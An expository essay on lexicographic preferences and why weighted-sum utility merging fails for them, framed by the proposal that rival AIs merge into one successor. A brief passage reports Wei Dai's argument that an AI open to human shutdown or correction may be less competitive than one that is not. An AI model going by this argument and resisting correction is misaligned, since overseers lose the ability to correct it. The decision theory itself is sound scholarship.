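# Lexicographic priorities and the failure of weighted-sum merging

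## Lexical priorities and mergers by weighted sum

A lexical, or lexicographic, order ranks options by the first priority and uses the next only to break exact ties. Dictionaries order words this way, using the second letter only for words that share the first. An agent with lexical values therefore prefers any gain in its first goal, however small, to any gain in its second. Someone who would never take a life for any amount of money has values of this kind, or at least thinks they do.

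Agents with lexical priorities pose a problem for weighted-sum merging, a proposal for how powerful rivals could avoid fighting. The rivals build one successor, give it everything they own, and have it maximise the sum of their utilities, each multiplied by a positive real weight. The proposal comes from discussions of advanced AI systems, and its mathematics comes from welfare economics. It assumes that each party's values fit on a scale of real numbers, but lexical values in general do not.

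### Preferences, lotteries and utility

Decision theory starts from preferences. An agent prefers X to Y when it considers X more desirable. The standard theory assumes that an agent can compare any two options (completeness) and that if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it also ranks X at least as high as Z (transitivity). A real-valued utility function assigns each option a real number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that such a function always exists for a finite list of options if the preferences are complete and transitive. The numbers represent only the order of the options, so a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam could have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or equally 300, 2 and 1.

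To measure how much better one option is than another, theorists use lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with stated probabilities. Suppose the traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The value of any lottery is its expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 which preferences can be represented this way. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and they must satisfy two more axioms. Strong independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred. Continuity requires that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly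 as good as Y, just as the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok.

The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for the three cities describe the traveller as well as 0, 3/4 and 1 do. Two people's utilities therefore have no common unit. Two travellers can rank all lotteries the same way even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the best of three bad options. Anyone who adds their utilities needs an exchange rate that doesn't come from their preferences over lotteries.

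Strong Pareto is a condition on a group's choices that needs no exchange rate. It requires the merged agent to rank X above Y if no party ranks X below Y and at least one ranks X above Y. A merged agent that broke this rule would pass up gains that make no one worse off, and its makers would have no reason to build it that way.

### The value handshake

In July 2008, the computer engineer Wei Dai posted the merger idea to the SL4 mailing list in *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008). He observed that two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. A merger removes some of these problems but adds agency costs, because the people who run the merged firm have their own interests. AIs could avoid agency costs by creating a third AI that optimises a weighted average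 of their two utility functions and transferring all their information and assets to it. Each would need to verify the new AI only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that a society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

The best-known version of the idea comes from *The Hour I First Believed*, by the blogger Scott Alexander. LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, quotes the passage in its entry on "values handshakes". In the example, humans have built an AI designed to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in Andromeda have built one designed to turn it into thumbtacks. If the two fought when they met, the loser would risk annihilation and both would waste resources. The winner might be left vulnerable to a third party, and a desperate loser might wreck everything. Both AIs can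 also predict who would win. If they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance, they can rewrite themselves into a single successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". The advantage of merging over a treaty that splits the universe is that every resource can go to the use it suits best.

The weights in this story stand for the AIs' relative strength, but maximising a weighted sum need not produce paperclips and thumbtacks in that ratio. Suppose a unit of matter makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack, and each AI's utility is the count of its own item. A successor that maximises 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks makes no thumbtacks, because a unit of matter adds 0.6 to the sum as a paperclip and only 0.4 as a thumbtack. If each utility is instead the logarithm of the count, the successor does split the matter 60-40, because 0.6 ln *p* + 0.4 ln (1 − *p*), where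 *p* is the share made into paperclips, is greatest at *p* = 0.6. So the outcome depends on the shape of the utilities as well as on the weights, and the parties must agree on the unit of each utility before "60-40" means anything.

Dai himself found a related difficulty within two months, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai 2008). In his example, one AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and otherwise nothing. The other has the same all-or-nothing goal for staples. A successor that maximises the sum will pursue whichever goal has the higher chance of success, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the other goal can foresee this and will refuse to merge. Both might accept a fair coin toss to choose the goal, but no expected-utility maximiser can rank a 50/50 lottery between two outcomes above both outcomes.

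The obvious repair is to toss the coin before building the successor, as a commenter proposed under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about how an AI should combine many people's preferences. Dai replied that the original agents would then pick the outcome themselves and use the coin only to reach it, while the resulting AI would not embody what they jointly wanted. This is a fair objection about what counts as a joint preference, but it seems less serious if the aim is only to avoid a war, since each party gets the expected utility it agreed to.

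Differences in belief are a bigger problem for weighted-sum merging. In Dai's other example, two AIs face a locked safe whose contents each values at 3 units. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units in its best other use. Each AI is 90% sure of its own guess, and the guesses differ. Separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its guess, so it goes ahead. A successor with averaged beliefs gives each guess a 45% chance, expects 1.35 units, and leaves the safe alone, so again the AIs refuse to merge. Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that, to avoid wasting possible gains in such cases, a jointly owned machine must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs and, over time, shift priority towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. A fixed weighted sum is adequate when the parties share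 the same beliefs, as the agents in the example below do.

Dai applied the merger idea to AI strategy in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. He argued that AIs able to combine their utility functions would not need laws to keep peace among themselves. He added that an AI built to let humans shut it down or alter it might be unable to merge with one that wasn't, which would make it less competitive.

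### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual argument for having the successor maximise a sum, rather than a product or the result of a vote, is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published long before anyone proposed merging AIs. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), Harsanyi studied an ethical question: how a judgment about the good of society should depend on the preferences of its members.

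Informally, suppose that the parties and the merged agent all have preferences over lotteries that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the merged agent respects the parties' unanimous judgments. Then the merged agent's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. Mongin (1994) writes this as *u* = Σ *aᵢuᵢ* + *b*, where *u* is the merged utility, the *uᵢ* are the parties' utilities, the *aᵢ* are weights, and *b* is a constant that affects no choice. This version requires only that the merged agent be indifferent whenever all the parties are. That condition allows zero or negative weights, since an agent that ignored A or wished it harm could still satisfy it. Adding strong Pareto makes the weights positive.

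*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains the proof, which can seem mysterious, with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each person's utility scale runs from 0 (coconut) to 1 (banana). Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, and Bob's for a strawberry is *s*. The social utility scale runs from 0 (coconuts for both) to 1 (bananas for both). The social utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob is *w*, and the social utility of the reverse is *v*.

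For Ann, an apple is exactly as good as a chance *a* of a banana. Bob gets a coconut either way, so by unanimity the social utility of an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is *aw*. In the same way, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann has social utility *sv*. Suppose a linked coin toss gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and both of them coconuts on tails. A split toss gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. In both tosses, Ann has half a chance of an apple and Bob has half a chance of a strawberry. Both are therefore indifferent between the tosses, so society must be too. If *x* is the social utility of the apple and strawberry together, then ½*x* = ½*aw* + ½*sv*, so *x* is the weighted sum *aw* + *sv*.

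Critch gives a more geometrical argument for weighted sums. If a machine may pick its policy at random, the pairs of expected utilities it can deliver to two players form a convex shape, with no dents in its edge. Every point where neither player can gain without the other losing then maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities. This argument is a useful second support for weighted sums because it does not require the machine to have coherent preferences of its own.

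Both arguments depend on numbers. Harsanyi's proof needs *a*, the exact probability of a banana that makes Ann indifferent, and continuity guarantees that this probability exists. Critch's argument needs each player's prospects to be a coordinate on a real axis. A lexical agent violates continuity, and without continuity the theorem takes a different form.

### Two agents with top priorities

Lexical rankings are used in serious work on choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an absolute prohibition on killing innocent people is perhaps best modelled as a lexical ranking. Bartha and DesRoches (2021) defend a lexicographic decision theory to make the precautionary principle precise.

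Two agents, A and B, have lists of this kind. A ranks options by the number of reefs kept, and then by its own energy supply. B ranks options by the number of archives kept, and then by its own energy supply. Each level in a list is called a tier, and each agent compares options on its top tier first. Neither agent cares about anything on the other's list. They are considering merging into a successor that will face three options. Each option can be written as a pair of vectors, the first for A and the second for B. For example, P = (3,0),(1,5) keeps three reefs and gives A no energy, and it keeps one archive and gives B five units of energy.

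| Option | A's vector (reefs, A's energy) | B's vector (archives, B's energy) | A's ranking | B's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 0) | (1, 5) | 1st | 3rd |
| Q | (2, 9) | (2, 0) | 2nd | 2nd |
| R | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | 3rd | 1st |

A ranks P first because P has three reefs and the others have two, so P's lack of energy doesn't affect its rank. Q and R are tied on reefs, so A compares their energy and prefers Q's nine units to R's four. B ranks P last because it keeps only one archive. Q and R are tied on archives, and B prefers the four units of energy in R to none in Q. A's order is therefore P, Q, R, and B's is R, Q, P.

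These orders are exact opposites, so strong Pareto does not rule out any of the three options. Writing down utilities that fit the rankings does not help either, because the order of three options does not determine the numbers. If A's utilities are 3, 2 and 1 and B's are 1, 2 and 3, an equally weighted sum gives every option 4. If A's are instead 10, 2 and 1, which fit A's ranking just as well, P gets 11 and Q and R get 4 each. The usual way to determine the numbers is to ask about lotteries. It is an open question what the merged agent should choose here.

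### Heavy weights and infinite value

A top priority differs from an ordinary value with a very large weight. An agent whose utility is 1,000 × reefs + energy scores P at 3,000, Q at 2,009 and R at 2,004, which matches A's order. But this agent would give up a reef for 1,001 units of energy, while A would not do so for any amount.

The difference is just as clear in lotteries. Suppose both agents choose between Q for certain and a gamble that yields P with probability *p* and R otherwise. The heavy-weight agent values the gamble at 2,004 + 996*p* and Q at 2,009, so it is indifferent when *p* is about half a percent and takes Q when *p* is lower. If A compares expected reefs first, it takes the gamble at every positive *p*, because the gamble offers 2 + *p* expected reefs and Q offers 2. At *p* = 0 the gamble is simply R, which A likes less than Q. A is therefore not indifferent at any probability,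 so its choices between the gamble and Q don't determine a utility for Q. Raising the weight to a million moves the heavy-weight agent's point of indifference to about five in a million but does not remove it.

Many human priorities that sound lexical are probably just large weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that plenty of people would say no gamble between death and a gain of ten dollars could be worth taking, yet they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite the small risk of being killed.

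Giving the top good infinite value fails in the opposite way. The best-known case is Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should try to believe in God because even a small chance of infinitely valuable salvation outweighs any finite loss. Hájek (2003) showed in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* that the conclusion does not follow. Someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only on heads also has infinite expected utility, since half of infinity is infinity. So does someone who wagers only if a die lands six, or who goes for a beer and has some small chance of ending up a believer. Every act then has the same infinite expected utility, which gives no basis for choosing between them.

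Agent A would be paralysed in the same way. If each reef had infinite value, three reefs would be worth no more than two, and P, Q and R would tie. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a reef would be worth as much as saving it for certain. A lexical agent has no such trouble: it prefers more reefs to fewer and a larger chance of a reef to a smaller one, and it does so before it looks at energy at all. Hájek's own repair of the wager uses exactly this structure. He splits value into a "heavenly" and an "earthly" part, and compares expected heavenly value first. A gamble that leads to the wager with probability *q* below 1 then has heavenly expectation *qp*, less than the *p* of wagering outright, where *p* is the probability that God exists. (Some richer number systems contain infinite quantities of different sizes, and they avoid the collapse by other means.)

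Hájek also describes a finite version. Only finitely many people ever give God's existence a positive real probability, so one of them gives the lowest, and a finite reward large enough to persuade that person will persuade the others too. The same reasoning shows when a heavy weight can replace a lexical priority. Suppose that A's energy always lies between 0 and 9 and that all probabilities are whole percentages. Two lotteries that differ in expected reefs then differ by at least 0.01, so any weight above 900 reproduces A's choices. Finer probabilities or larger supplies of energy would require a larger weight, and if there is no limit on either, no finite weight is large enough. A might still accept a successor with a weight of 1,000 if it were sure of the limits. Otherwise, it would be accepting a successor that could one day trade a reef for energy.

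## Why no real-valued function represents a lexical order

A large weight on reefs reproduces A's choices only while energy and probabilities stay within known limits. Replacing the weighted sum with a more elaborate utility function does not always help. In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu showed that some lexical orders cannot be represented by any real-valued function. His paper was mainly about which rankings do have a utility function, and he gave the lexical order as an example of one that doesn't. Suppes's 1955 review of *Decision Processes*, the book that contained the paper, mentioned the example in a single sentence in parentheses. It is now a standard counterexample in economics textbooks.

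### Debreu's argument

The argument depends on the difference between countable and uncountable sets. A set is countable if its members can be put in a numbered list, possibly endless, with each member at some finite position. The whole numbers are countable, and so are the fractions, or rational numbers, which can be listed by writing 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in one row, 2/1, 2/2, 2/3 and so on in the next, and reading the grid diagonal by diagonal. The real numbers, which also include non-fractions such as √2, are uncountable. For any numbered list of decimals, one can use the digits 4 and 5 to write a new decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. This decimal is not on the list, so no list contains every real number. Even so, there is a fraction between any two different real numbers.

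Now let the options be pairs of real numbers (*x*, *y*), which A ranks lexically. To make both tiers continuous, let *x* be the area of reef kept, in square kilometres, and *y* be A's energy. Suppose some function *u* gives every pair a real number, with higher numbers for preferred pairs.

1. Take any area *x*. A prefers (*x*, 1) to (*x*, 0), because the areas tie and the first pair has more energy. So *u*(*x*, 1) is greater than *u*(*x*, 0), and an interval of real numbers lies between them. Every area has an interval of this kind.
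2. The intervals for different areas cannot overlap. If *x*′ is larger than *x*, A prefers (*x*′, 0) to (*x*, 1), so the whole interval for *x*′ lies above the whole interval for *x*.
3. Each interval contains a fraction. Assign to each area whichever fraction in its interval comes earliest on the numbered list of fractions. Different areas get different fractions, because their intervals don't overlap.
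4. Every real number *x* now has a fraction of its own, so the real numbers could go on a numbered list in the order of their fractions. That is impossible, because they are uncountable. So *u* does not exist.

Dean's lecture slides, *Utility Maximization 2*, prove this with only two values of *y* for the lower tier, so it would be enough for A to care whether its power is on or off. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, extends the argument to other pairs of criteria. The argument requires the top criterion to have uncountably many levels, each shared by two options that differ on the lower criterion.

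Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, describes the lexical plane as a real line with another copy of the line attached at each point, and a single real line has no room for all the copies. Compressing energy into a small range does not help, because some reef areas will always differ by less than that range. For example, *u* = *x* + *y*/(1 + *y*) keeps the energy term below 1, but it gives (1, 9) a utility of 1.9 and (1.01, 0) a utility of 1.01, although A prefers the second pair because it has more reef. Dividing the energy term by 1,000 corrects this mistake, but the function can still misrank pairs whose reef areas differ by less than about a thousandth of a square kilometre.

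Allowing *u* to have sudden jumps does not help. The lexical ranking itself has jumps: A prefers (1, 1) to (1, 0), but ranks the nearby (0.999, 1) below (1, 0). Some rankings with jumps do have utility functions. A walker who values only complete kilometres of footpath is indifferent between 1 and 1.9 kilometres and prefers 2, and the length rounded down is a utility function for that ranking. For A, however, *u* would have to jump at every area *x* to leave a range of values for the different energy levels. A function that rises with *x* can have only countably many jumps, because each jump skips a separate interval and the line has room for only countably many of these, while there are uncountably many areas. Debreu's proof covers this case because it never assumes that *u* is continuous.

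Debreu proved a more general result in 1964, which Knoblauch (2003), in *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences*, uses: any ranking that has a utility function also has a continuous one. "Continuous" here depends on which options are close together in the ranking, so 1.99 and 2 kilometres of footpath don't count as close for the walker. In this sense, allowing discontinuous functions adds no new rankings at all. (This is a property of functions. The continuity axiom is a separate condition on preferences over lotteries.)

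### A test for any ranking

A complete, transitive ranking has a real-valued utility function if and only if the options include a countable "order-dense" set. A set is order-dense if, whenever the agent prefers X to Y, at least one option in the set ranks no higher than X and no lower than Y. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, attributes this test to the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff and to Debreu.

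If such a set exists, it yields a utility function. With the benchmarks numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, an option scores 1/2ⁿ if it ranks above benchmark *n*, half of that if it ties with benchmark *n*, and nothing if it ranks below. Its utility is the sum of these scores. If the agent prefers X to Y, X scores at least as much as Y on every benchmark and more on the one that separates them, so X has the higher utility.

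The test also works in the other direction. Given a utility function, we can pick one option whose utility falls inside each interval with fractions as endpoints, if there is one. These options separate every pair except those on either side of a gap in the utilities. Adding the options in those pairs keeps the set countable because the gaps don't overlap. Fishburn (1970) proves both directions in full in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*.

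The ranking of real numbers by size passes the test, with the fractions as benchmarks, but the lexical plane fails it. Any option that ranks between (*x*, 1) and (*x*, 0) must have the same first coordinate *x*, so a benchmark that separates this pair can't separate the corresponding pair for any other value of *x*. Each value of *x* therefore needs its own benchmark, and there are uncountably many values.

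A ranking can lack a real-valued representation even when the options differ in only one quantity. In Fishburn's example, the options are the numbers from −1 to 1. The agent prefers numbers further from zero, and prefers the positive of two equally distant numbers. Nothing ranks between 0.3 and −0.3, so one of them has to be a benchmark, and the same is true of every other such pair. This is also a lexical order, with distance from zero as the top tier and sign as the second.

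### Countable menus

If there are only finitely or countably many options, all of them can be benchmarks, so every complete, transitive ranking of them has a real-valued utility function, even if the ranking is lexical. Debreu's theorem alone therefore does not rule out a utility function for an agent with a finite menu.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give the example of a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. One customer always prefers a seat farther back and, within a row, a seat farther left. Numbering the seats from 1 for the worst to 2,000 for the best gives her utilities. These happen to equal a weighted sum, 50 × row − column + 1, where rows count from the screen and columns from the left. A weight of 50 on rows is large enough to give them priority because columns never differ by more than 49.

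For A's ranking of P, Q and R, the same procedure gives utilities of 3, 2 and 1. A more useful function is

*u* = reefs + energy/(1 + energy),

which gives P = 3, Q = 2.9 and R = 2.8. When A counts whole reefs, this is the right order for any number of reefs and any amount of energy. One more reef adds 1, and the energy term never reaches 1. No fixed weight on reefs can do this.

Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, prove that when each tier has a utility function of its own, a lexical ranking has a real-valued utility function if and only if every tier except possibly the last has countably many levels. For example, the ranking has a utility function if the top tier can be any fraction and the second tier any real number. Although there are always more fractions between any two, there are only countably many in total, so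 we can list them and set aside a stretch of utilities of length 1/2ᵏ for the *k*-th. We then arrange the stretches in the order of the fractions and fit the second tier into each one. If the two tiers are swapped, the ranking has no utility function.

These results make lexical priorities hard to detect from ordinary choices. Shi and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which about two-thirds of the subjects used lexical rules to evaluate smartphones. A shop sells finitely many phones, so a real-valued utility function could also represent each of those subjects' rankings of the phones on sale.

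### Lotteries over three outcomes

A function that ranks sure outcomes correctly can still rank lotteries incorrectly. If A compares expected reefs first, it prefers even a small chance of P, with R otherwise, to Q for certain. But if the chance of P is 5%, the lottery's expected *u* is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 2.8 = 2.81, which is less than Q's 2.9. Debreu's argument shows that no real-valued function of lotteries can represent A's preferences, even one that doesn't take expected values.

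Suppose there are only three outcomes, which an agent values at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). For A, these could be one reef, one unit of energy, and nothing. A lottery that yields the reef with probability *p* and the energy with probability *q* has the expected value (*p*, *q*). Since *p* and *q* can be any probabilities that add up to at most 1, the lotteries fill a triangle in the plane. If A compares expected reefs first and expected energy second (the kind of preference that Hausner's theorem, from the same 1954 book, describes), it ranks the triangle lexically. For every *p* below 1, the triangle contains both (*p*, 0) and (*p*, 1 − *p*), and A prefers the second. A real-valued utility function would therefore have to give each such *p* its own interval of utilities, with no two intervals overlapping. This is impossible even with three outcomes, because there are uncountably many values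 of *p* and the real line can contain only countably many such intervals.

The same happens with P, Q and R. Suppose one lottery yields P with probability *p* and otherwise Q, while another yields P with probability *p* and otherwise R. Both offer 2 + *p* expected reefs, but the first offers more energy, so A prefers it at every *p* below 1. B has the opposite preference, because both lotteries offer 2 − *p* expected archives and the second gives B more energy. So although a utility function can represent each agent's ranking of the three options, none can represent either agent's ranking of the lotteries over them.

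This argument assumes that the probability can take any real value, and one could object that no physical device allows this. A finite run of coin tosses, for example, produces only fractions. If probabilities are whole percentages, as before, a large enough weight reproduces the lexical order. If they can be any fraction, the lotteries are still countable, so some real-valued function ranks them correctly.

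However, that function cannot be an expected utility, which a weighted-sum merger needs. As with heavy weights, however high the reef's utility, a small enough chance of it has less expected utility than the unit of energy for certain, whereas A prefers any chance of the reef. Fractions can be as small as this requires. For merging agents, this simpler failure matters more than Debreu's because it doesn't depend on uncountable sets. Debreu's theorem adds that when all real probabilities are available, no other real-valued function can represent A's preferences either.

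### Utility as an ordered list

Debreu's example prompted the economist John Chipman to propose in 1960 that utility is by nature a lexically ordered vector rather than a single number. In Chipman's theory, an agent has an ordered list of utility functions, and the first one that distinguishes two options decides between them. Mandler points out that Debreu's ordering of pairs of numbers is then easy to represent with two functions, one for each coordinate.

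According to *Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (2024), Chipman thought a vector easier to understand than a real number, and preferable even when a real-valued utility exists. He also objected that a real-valued utility requires a countable order-dense set, and that countability has no intuitive economic appeal. Fishburn, who worked within the standard theory, conceded that the condition has no simple interpretation. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since nothing about caring for reefs suggests that an agent's preferences should contain a countable set of benchmarks.

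Chipman also showed that every complete, transitive ranking has a lexical representation if the list can be long enough. Mandler gives a simple construction. For each option *z*, we ask whether any other option is at least as good as *z*. These yes-or-no questions, put in a suitable sequence, reproduce the ranking. The sequence may be as long as the menu, and if the menu is uncountable, so is the list. Since every complete, transitive ranking has a lexical utility in this broad sense, attributing one to an agent tells us nothing more about its values unless the list is short.

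Mandler measures how concisely a ranking can be represented by the number of questions needed. A ranking with *n* levels needs log₂ *n* questions, rounded up, so the 2,000 cinema seats need 11. A's ranking of P, Q and R needs two: does the option keep three reefs, and if not, does it provide more than four units of energy? Debreu's lexical order also counts as concise by this measure, which supports Chipman's view that a ranking is not complicated just because it lacks a real-valued utility.

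Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, notes that some complete, transitive rankings cannot be represented even by a list of countably many utilities. The economist Vicki Knoblauch studied when a finite list is enough and proved an existence theorem in *Lexicographic orders and preference representation* (2000). In her 2003 paper, she concluded that a ranking with a finite lexical representation has a continuous one exactly when an ordinary utility function represents the ranking in some neighbourhood of each option. Continuity here means that options close together in the ranking have vectors close together in the lexical order.

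The full lexical plane meets this condition, because the options just above and just below (*x*, *y*) all have the same *x*, and *y* ranks them. The triangle of lotteries fails it, because (*p*, 0) is the worst lottery that offers the reef with probability *p*, so the lotteries just below it have slightly smaller values of *p*. Any range of these values, however narrow, includes uncountably many, each with its own lotteries to rank by energy. The triangle still has a lexical representation, with *p* first and *q* second, but not a continuous one.

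Knoblauch also describes how a group can come to have lexical preferences when none of its members do. Each executive in a team has a real-valued utility function. The top executive makes every choice unless she is indifferent, in which case she passes it to her deputy, who does the same. The team's ranking has a lexical representation, with one executive's utility in each tier, but it may have no real-valued one. It also satisfies strong Pareto, because if nobody ranks X below Y, the first executive who isn't indifferent must prefer X. A merged agent could therefore respect its makers' unanimous preferences and still have no real-valued utility function, even if each maker had one.

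## Expected utility without the continuity axiom

Agent A's preferences over lotteries have no real-valued utility function, but they satisfy completeness, transitivity and strong independence, and violate only the fourth von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, continuity. To check this, we can write each lottery as its expected vector, with expected reefs first and expected energy second.

Any two vectors either match or differ at some first position, and A's preference depends on that position, so A's preferences are complete. They are also transitive, because if X beats Y and Y beats Z, X beats Z at whichever of the two deciding positions comes first. They also satisfy independence. Suppose X = (*x*₁, *x*₂) and Y = (*y*₁, *y*₂) are each mixed with the same third option, with X and Y each having probability *α* in their own mixture. The differences between the two vectors shrink from *x*₁ − *y*₁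 and *x*₂ − *y*₂ to *α*(*x*₁ − *y*₁) and *α*(*x*₂ − *y*₂). Since *α* is positive, the first nonzero difference keeps its sign, and A's preference stays the same. For example, mixing Q and R half and half with P gives (2.5, 4.5) and (2.5, 2), and A still prefers the mixture that contains Q.

Continuity fails because A prefers Q to R but prefers any gamble between P and R over Q, however small the chance of P.

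The axiom can also fail because A refuses any chance of the worst option, however small. Suppose the worst option has one reef and 100 units of energy. A lottery that yields Q with probability *p* and the worst option otherwise has 1 + *p* expected reefs, so A ranks it below R's two reefs at every *p* below 1. At *p* = 1 the lottery is Q, which A ranks above R.

### Hausner's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered lexicographic utility. According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), the mathematicians Melvin Hausner and James Wendel worked out the necessary algebra in 1952, and Hausner applied it to lotteries in 1954. By his theorem, an agent whose preferences are complete, transitive and independent, but not necessarily continuous, has an ordered list of utility functions and ranks lotteries by comparing their expected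 utilities lexically in that order. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries this way satisfies the three axioms. If continuity also holds, the list has a single entry, and the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) sketches a proof that shows how the tiers arise. With three outcomes (one reef, one unit of energy, and nothing), a move from one lottery to another changes the probabilities of the reef and the energy, so we can draw it as an arrow in a plane. By independence, A's opinion of a move depends only on the arrow's direction. The moves that A welcomes form a cone, because adding two welcome arrows or lengthening one gives another welcome arrow.

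By a standard theorem of geometry, there is a line through the origin with every welcome arrow either on it or on one side of it. For A, this is the line along which the chance of the reef stays the same, and the distance from it gives the first utility function. The welcome arrows on the line are those that raise the chance of energy and leave the chance of the reef unchanged. Repeating the step within the line gives the second utility function. Each repetition removes a dimension, so an agent with *n* possible outcomes needs at most *n* − 1 tiers. Under continuity, no welcome arrow would lie on the first line, and the process would stop after the first utility function.

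Blume and colleagues add that with infinitely many outcomes, the list may have to be infinite unless a further axiom limits it. Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derives the tiers by sorting the gaps between options into classes. For A, the gap between P and Q is in the class of reef-sized gaps, and the gap between Q and R is in a lower class.

### How far preferences determine the vector

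An ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, and A's preferences over lotteries determine everything else about it. A lexical utility has more freedom. If (*u*₁, *u*₂) represents an agent with two tiers, then so does any pair of the form

new *u*₁ = *a*·*u*₁ + *b*

new *u*₂ = *c*·*u*₂ + *k*·*u*₁ + *d*

where *a* and *c* are positive and *b*, *d* and *k* are any numbers at all. No other pair of expected utilities represents the same agent. In matrix terms, the vector is unique up to a shift and multiplication by a lower-triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries. "Lower-triangular" means that a tier may absorb multiples of the tiers above it, but never of those below.

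The numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* set the unit and zero of each tier. The unfamiliar number, *k*, adds a multiple of the first tier to the second. This doesn't change any choice, because A looks at the second tier only when two lotteries tie on the first, and then *k*·*u*₁ adds the same amount to both. The table below shows A's original vectors transformed with two different values of *k*.

| Option | Original (*k* = 0) | *k* = 10 | *k* = −4 |
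|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 0) | (3, 30) | (3, −12) |
| Q | (2, 9) | (2, 29) | (2, 1) |
| R | (2, 4) | (2, 24) | (2, −4) |

All three columns describe the same agent, with the same choices among all lotteries over P, Q and R. P has the lowest second number in the original column and the highest with *k* = 10, so A's preferences don't determine whether P or Q is better on the second tier. They do rank Q above R on that tier, because Q and R have equal numbers of reefs and Q's second number is 5 higher than R's in every column. Only a change of unit could alter that gap.

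This holds even though energy is a physical quantity and P supplies less of it than Q. A utility represents what an agent would choose, and A never has to compare the energy in P with the energy in Q, because A's first priority, reefs, already settles the choice. We could equally describe A's second priority as "energy" or as "energy plus ten times the number of reefs". A merger that added A's second number to B's would therefore depend on a quantity that A's preferences do not determine.

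We cannot change the first tier in this way. If we added 0.2 × energy to the reef count, P would score 3 and Q would score 3.8, which would reverse A's ranking of the two.

### Rewards that put safety first

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extended Hausner's theorem to agents that make a series of choices. They work in reinforcement learning, where a system receives a number, called the reward, after each step and learns to collect as much as it can. The "reward hypothesis" is the view that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) discusses a theorem by Bowling and colleagues (2023) on when this is true. A reward that depends only on the current step can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom about timing. A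 lexical agent's preferences violate continuity, so no reward of this kind can represent them.

Shakerinava and colleagues therefore allow the reward to be a vector. They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent's state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. They also assume that past events never change the agent's preferences about the future. In the resulting "lexicographic" Markov decision processes, if an event *e* is followed by a sequence of events *τ*, the utility of the whole is

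*u*(*e*, then *τ*) = *r*(*e*) + Γ(*e*)·*u*(*τ*).

Here *r*(*e*) is a reward vector. Γ(*e*) takes the place of the usual discount factor, the number that makes later rewards count for less. It is a lower-triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries, or zero if *e* ends the process. The matrix comes directly from the uniqueness clause. Since *e* doesn't change how the agent ranks futures, the utilities with and without *e* describe the same preferences, so they can differ only by a transformation that the clause allows. Earlier work usually assumed that Γ was diagonal, which leaves out the possibility of adding a multiple of one tier to the next. (The theorem gives a finite number of tiers, although event sequences of every length form an infinite set, which is where Blume and colleagues found that a finite list might not be enough.)

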